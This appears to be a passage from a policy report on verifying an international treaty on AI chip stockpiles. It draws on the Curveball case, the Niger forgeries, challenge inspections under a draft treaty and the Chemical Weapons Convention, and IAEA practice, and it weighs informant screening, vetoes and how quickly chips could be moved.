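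The BND passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him and claimed that he would not talk to them. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the DIA branch handling the reports did not try to check him. Its officials thought their job was only to pass on information, and that judging it was up to the analysts. The analysts could judge whether the story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had been where he claimed.

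There were early warnings about him. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, reported that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the BND could not find him and described him as out of control. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it would normally consider some of his behaviour typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his story.

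Satellite images also contradicted him by showing a wall across the path that he said the mobile factories used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Iraq had hidden weapons successfully before 1991, so the analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. If a verifier reasoned this way about chips, an empty warehouse would count as proof of a stockpile, and no accused state could clear itself.

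In October 2002 an official US assessment stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It cited several sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile factories to make them, but nearly all the information came from one source, Curveball. The three others had supplied one report each, and one of them took back his story in 2003. The DIA had already warned colleagues that another was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again.

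Counting such reports as independent confirmation can produce false certainty, and so can counting a hundred reports from one person as separate sources. If a report starts with a 25% chance of being right, three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more likely if the report is right than if it is wrong, would raise that chance to 99.7%, but if all three are worthless, it stays at 25%.

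In the autumn of 2002 a BND representative privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned that the BND would deny this in public. In December the BND again refused the CIA access to Curveball but agreed that the Americans could use his information publicly. Secretary of State Colin Powell, who had not been told about the doubts, used it at the United Nations on 5 February 2003.

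After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA took for mobile weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. In March 2004 the Germans finally let the CIA question Curveball, who could not explain the contradictions in his story. Two months later the CIA withdrew his reports. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam Hussein (Common Dreams, 2011).

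He does not seem to have been a planted defector. The inquiry found that the main Iraqi exile group had not directed him, as quoted in the New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*. The inquiry may have repeated a false confirmation, however. It stated that American analysts had replicated his mobile laboratories, but according to Aftergood's *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (2006), the arms-control expert Milton Leitenberg concluded that the analysts had only made drawings.

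The same inquiry describes a check that worked. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The CIA took more than six months to examine them. When the IAEA received copies, it recognised them as forgeries immediately. The signatures were false, some officials had the wrong titles, and one paper dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. A forged chip invoice could contain similar mistakes, so a verifier should examine the documents directly instead of relying on another agency's summary.

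A verifier could avoid several of the errors in the Curveball case by giving one team responsibility for checking the informant and requiring it to question him directly. The verifier should also trace every confirming report to its origin and withdraw discredited reports from every file that uses them. If a national intelligence service protects its source by refusing access, as the BND did, the verifier should treat the information as a lead to investigate, not as evidence for an accusation.

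### What each remedy costs

Authorities can also try to discourage false reports before people send them. The table combines the first screen with each of three such remedies and compares the results with those of the second test. In these invented figures, penalties deter 50% of false reports and 20% of true ones, refunds deter 20% and 5%, and a ban on anonymous reports removes 60% and 50%.

| Remedy | True reports sent | False reports sent | True reports left after checks | False reports left after checks | Share that are true |
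|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Penalties for lying | 16 | 490 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 34% |
| Refund of rewards | 19 | 784 | 15.2 | 39.2 | 28% |
| No anonymous reports | 10 | 392 | 8 | 19.6 | 29% |
| Second test, no other remedy | 20 | 980 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 77% |

On these assumptions, penalties lose as many true reports as the second test but leave six times as many false ones. Different assumptions would change the figures, but the second test would still have the advantage that honest people need not fear it, because it begins after they have reported.

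Penalties are still useful against people who knowingly lie, provided the law protects honest mistakes, as the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would. They would not deter an agent sent by his government.

If the authority pays rewards only after inspectors have counted the chips, it won't need the refunds Szilard proposed for rewards paid too early. In the meantime, it could give temporary protection and living expenses to informants who flee their country and decide on permanent asylum later, though some people would make false reports just to get the temporary protection.

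Refusing anonymous reports would do the most harm when the stockpile belongs to a government. A better rule would be to accept them but require independent evidence before an inspection.

### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

Once a report passes these checks, someone has to inspect the site. In its own territory, a government can get a search warrant and arrive without warning. Between states, the usual tool is a challenge inspection, in which one party to an agreement requests a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another's territory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that inspectors need the host's consent, and that this can give the host time to hide a violation.

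Under Article X of the MIRI draft, any party can request a challenge inspection based on credible information. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve it by consensus. The host then has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Both the requesting state and the host must approve the inspectors. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

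The consensus rule would let China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory or in an allied country. An accused power that allowed the visit would still have a say in who the inspectors were. The rule might work well for sites outside China and the United States, provided that the two powers agreed.

A veto gives other states some evidence about whether a state is cheating. Suppose a cheating state would veto an inspection 90% of the time and an honest one 10%. A veto would then raise a 77% suspicion to about 97%. But an honest state might often veto inspections to protect military secrets. If it vetoed half of all requests, a veto would raise the suspicion only to 85%.

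Under the draft treaty, the accuser could still act after a veto. The United States and China would keep their own intelligence operations, and Article XII allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if there is credible evidence of a forbidden AI project. A false report would therefore be most dangerous when inspectors could not disprove it. Excluding the accused state from the vote would reduce this danger, but the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty without a veto.

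The limit of 20 inspections a year is easier to defend, since it stops a rival from using constant visits to disrupt or spy on a country. In the screening example, if each report named a different site in one country, inspecting the 65 that passed the first screen would take more than three years, while the 17 that passed both screens could be inspected within one year. A cheating state could try to use up the limit by planting false reports about empty warehouses in its own territory, so the verifier should keep some inspections in reserve.

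### Moving the chips in 24 hours

An owner could move boxed chips before inspectors arrived. Ten thousand H100s would take up 625 pallets. At three minutes a pallet, one forklift would need 31 hours to load them, and four would need about eight. The owner would also need about thirty lorries and somewhere to send them. A thousand H100s would fill three or four lorries, which one forklift could load in just over three hours. Two servers, with 16 chips between them, would fit in a van.

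Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this. During the 24 hours, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may inspect people and vehicles that leave. But those officials need time to get there. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach declared facilities within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and a secret warehouse could be further away. An owner with four forklifts could empty it before the officials arrive.

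The accused power would also have more than 24 hours' warning, because as a council member it would hear of the request before the 24 hours began. If the accuser first asked for an explanation under the treaty's dispute procedure, the accused power could take five days to answer.

The accuser could reduce these problems by arranging to watch the site before it makes the request. Inspectors stationed at declared data centres in the same country might reach the exits within a few hours. Satellites could follow a line of lorries, though not through clouds or into a tunnel. Evidence of a running data centre is much harder to remove, because its power lines and cooling equipment would remain even if the owner took the chips away.

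Finding a building empty is weaker evidence of innocence if the owner could easily have cleared it. Suppose the verifier was 77% sure that the chips were there. If a guilty owner had an 80% chance of removing them in time, finding nothing should lower the suspicion only to 72%. If watchers at the exits had cut that chance to 10%, the suspicion should fall to 25%. Watching the exits therefore also protects an innocent state, because it makes an empty building stronger evidence in the state's favour.

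### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The convention's voting rule is much tougher on the accused than theirs. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The council can also consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the cost.

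Inspectors get access more slowly under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the MIRI draft. The host can take up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them into the site, though it must record the vehicles that leave in the meantime. The delay matters less for chemical weapons than for chips, because chemical weapons production can leave residues that inspectors may detect long afterwards, while chips taken from a warehouse in sealed boxes leave no such traces.

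No state appears to have ever requested one of these inspections. A government may fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, retaliation from the accused state, or the exposure of its own sources. The right to request one may still deter some violations, but nobody has tested whether the procedure would work against a state that resisted.

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, but inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated with them. The OPCW (2026), the body that enforces the Convention, reports that its staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025, interviewed experts from the old programme and collected about 6,000 documents. The authorities handed over more than 50,000 additional pages in January 2026. At least two of the 20 locations may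 be ones that Syria should have declared.

In May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared munitions in Syria, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Former staff could speak more safely once the government that had employed them was gone. A change of government might also expose hidden chips, but their owner could have used them by then.

### How the nuclear agency handles outside information

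The IAEA has long used information that other states supply about a suspect state, though its *Information collection and evaluation* describes such third-party information as a very small part of what it uses. States and organisations provide this information voluntarily. The agency validates it, compares it with other evidence and raises any questions with the accused state. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the IAEA makes little use of intelligence from states' own satellites and other sensors because that intelligence also needs independent confirmation.

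Third-party information matters more in disputes than its small volume suggests. An article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Russian journal, claims that almost all the IAEA board's findings that a state had broken its safeguards obligations were based on it. That could be true despite the small volume, because routine declarations produce most of the paperwork but lead to far fewer accusations.

The provider keeps some control over how the agency uses the information. In 2009, after press reports that the agency was withholding information about Iran, the IAEA (2009) explained that its reports to the board had described all the information that it had confirmed and had permission to share with Iran. If the provider refuses permission, the agency may know more than it can tell the accused state. The MIRI draft gives providers much less control, because the United States and China would both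 receive everything.

Critics consider the IAEA's process too opaque. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a critique by people with experience inside the agency, which describes states handing material to senior officials or giving closed briefings in their embassies. The critics found no transparent way to authenticate the material and no established way to show it to the accused state. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, said it took no information "at face value", according to Crisis Group. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that member states were not all satisfied, and that in September 2012 they asked him to explain how the agency combined its sources.

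Iran has used this weakness to refuse to answer the agency's questions. It argued that papers based on fabricated intelligence gave the agency no right to make requests, and that Iran did not have to consider any it made. A state accused of hiding chips could make the same argument, and after the Curveball case some other governments might believe it.

The IAEA can also request a special inspection, which goes beyond its routine visits, and the accused state cannot veto the request. The agency requested one in North Korea in 1993, after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium there. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, argued in 2010 for a special inspection in Syria, but the agency did not carry one out. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013), a legal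 blog post about a suspected Iranian site, argues that even specialists misunderstand what these inspections are.

Nuclear inspectors can keep asking questions for years. According to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA was still assessing whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material more than two decades after the exiles exposed Natanz. A chip verifier could not wait that long, because a hidden cluster could finish a banned training run in days.

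A chip verifier would have to raise a specific concern with the accused state without exposing the informant. If a report contains a serial number, the verifier could trace the sale and ask the state where those chips are now, without mentioning the report. If the report contains nothing the verifier can confirm elsewhere, it would have to request an inspection on grounds it cannot disclose, and the accused state would have a plausible reason to refuse.
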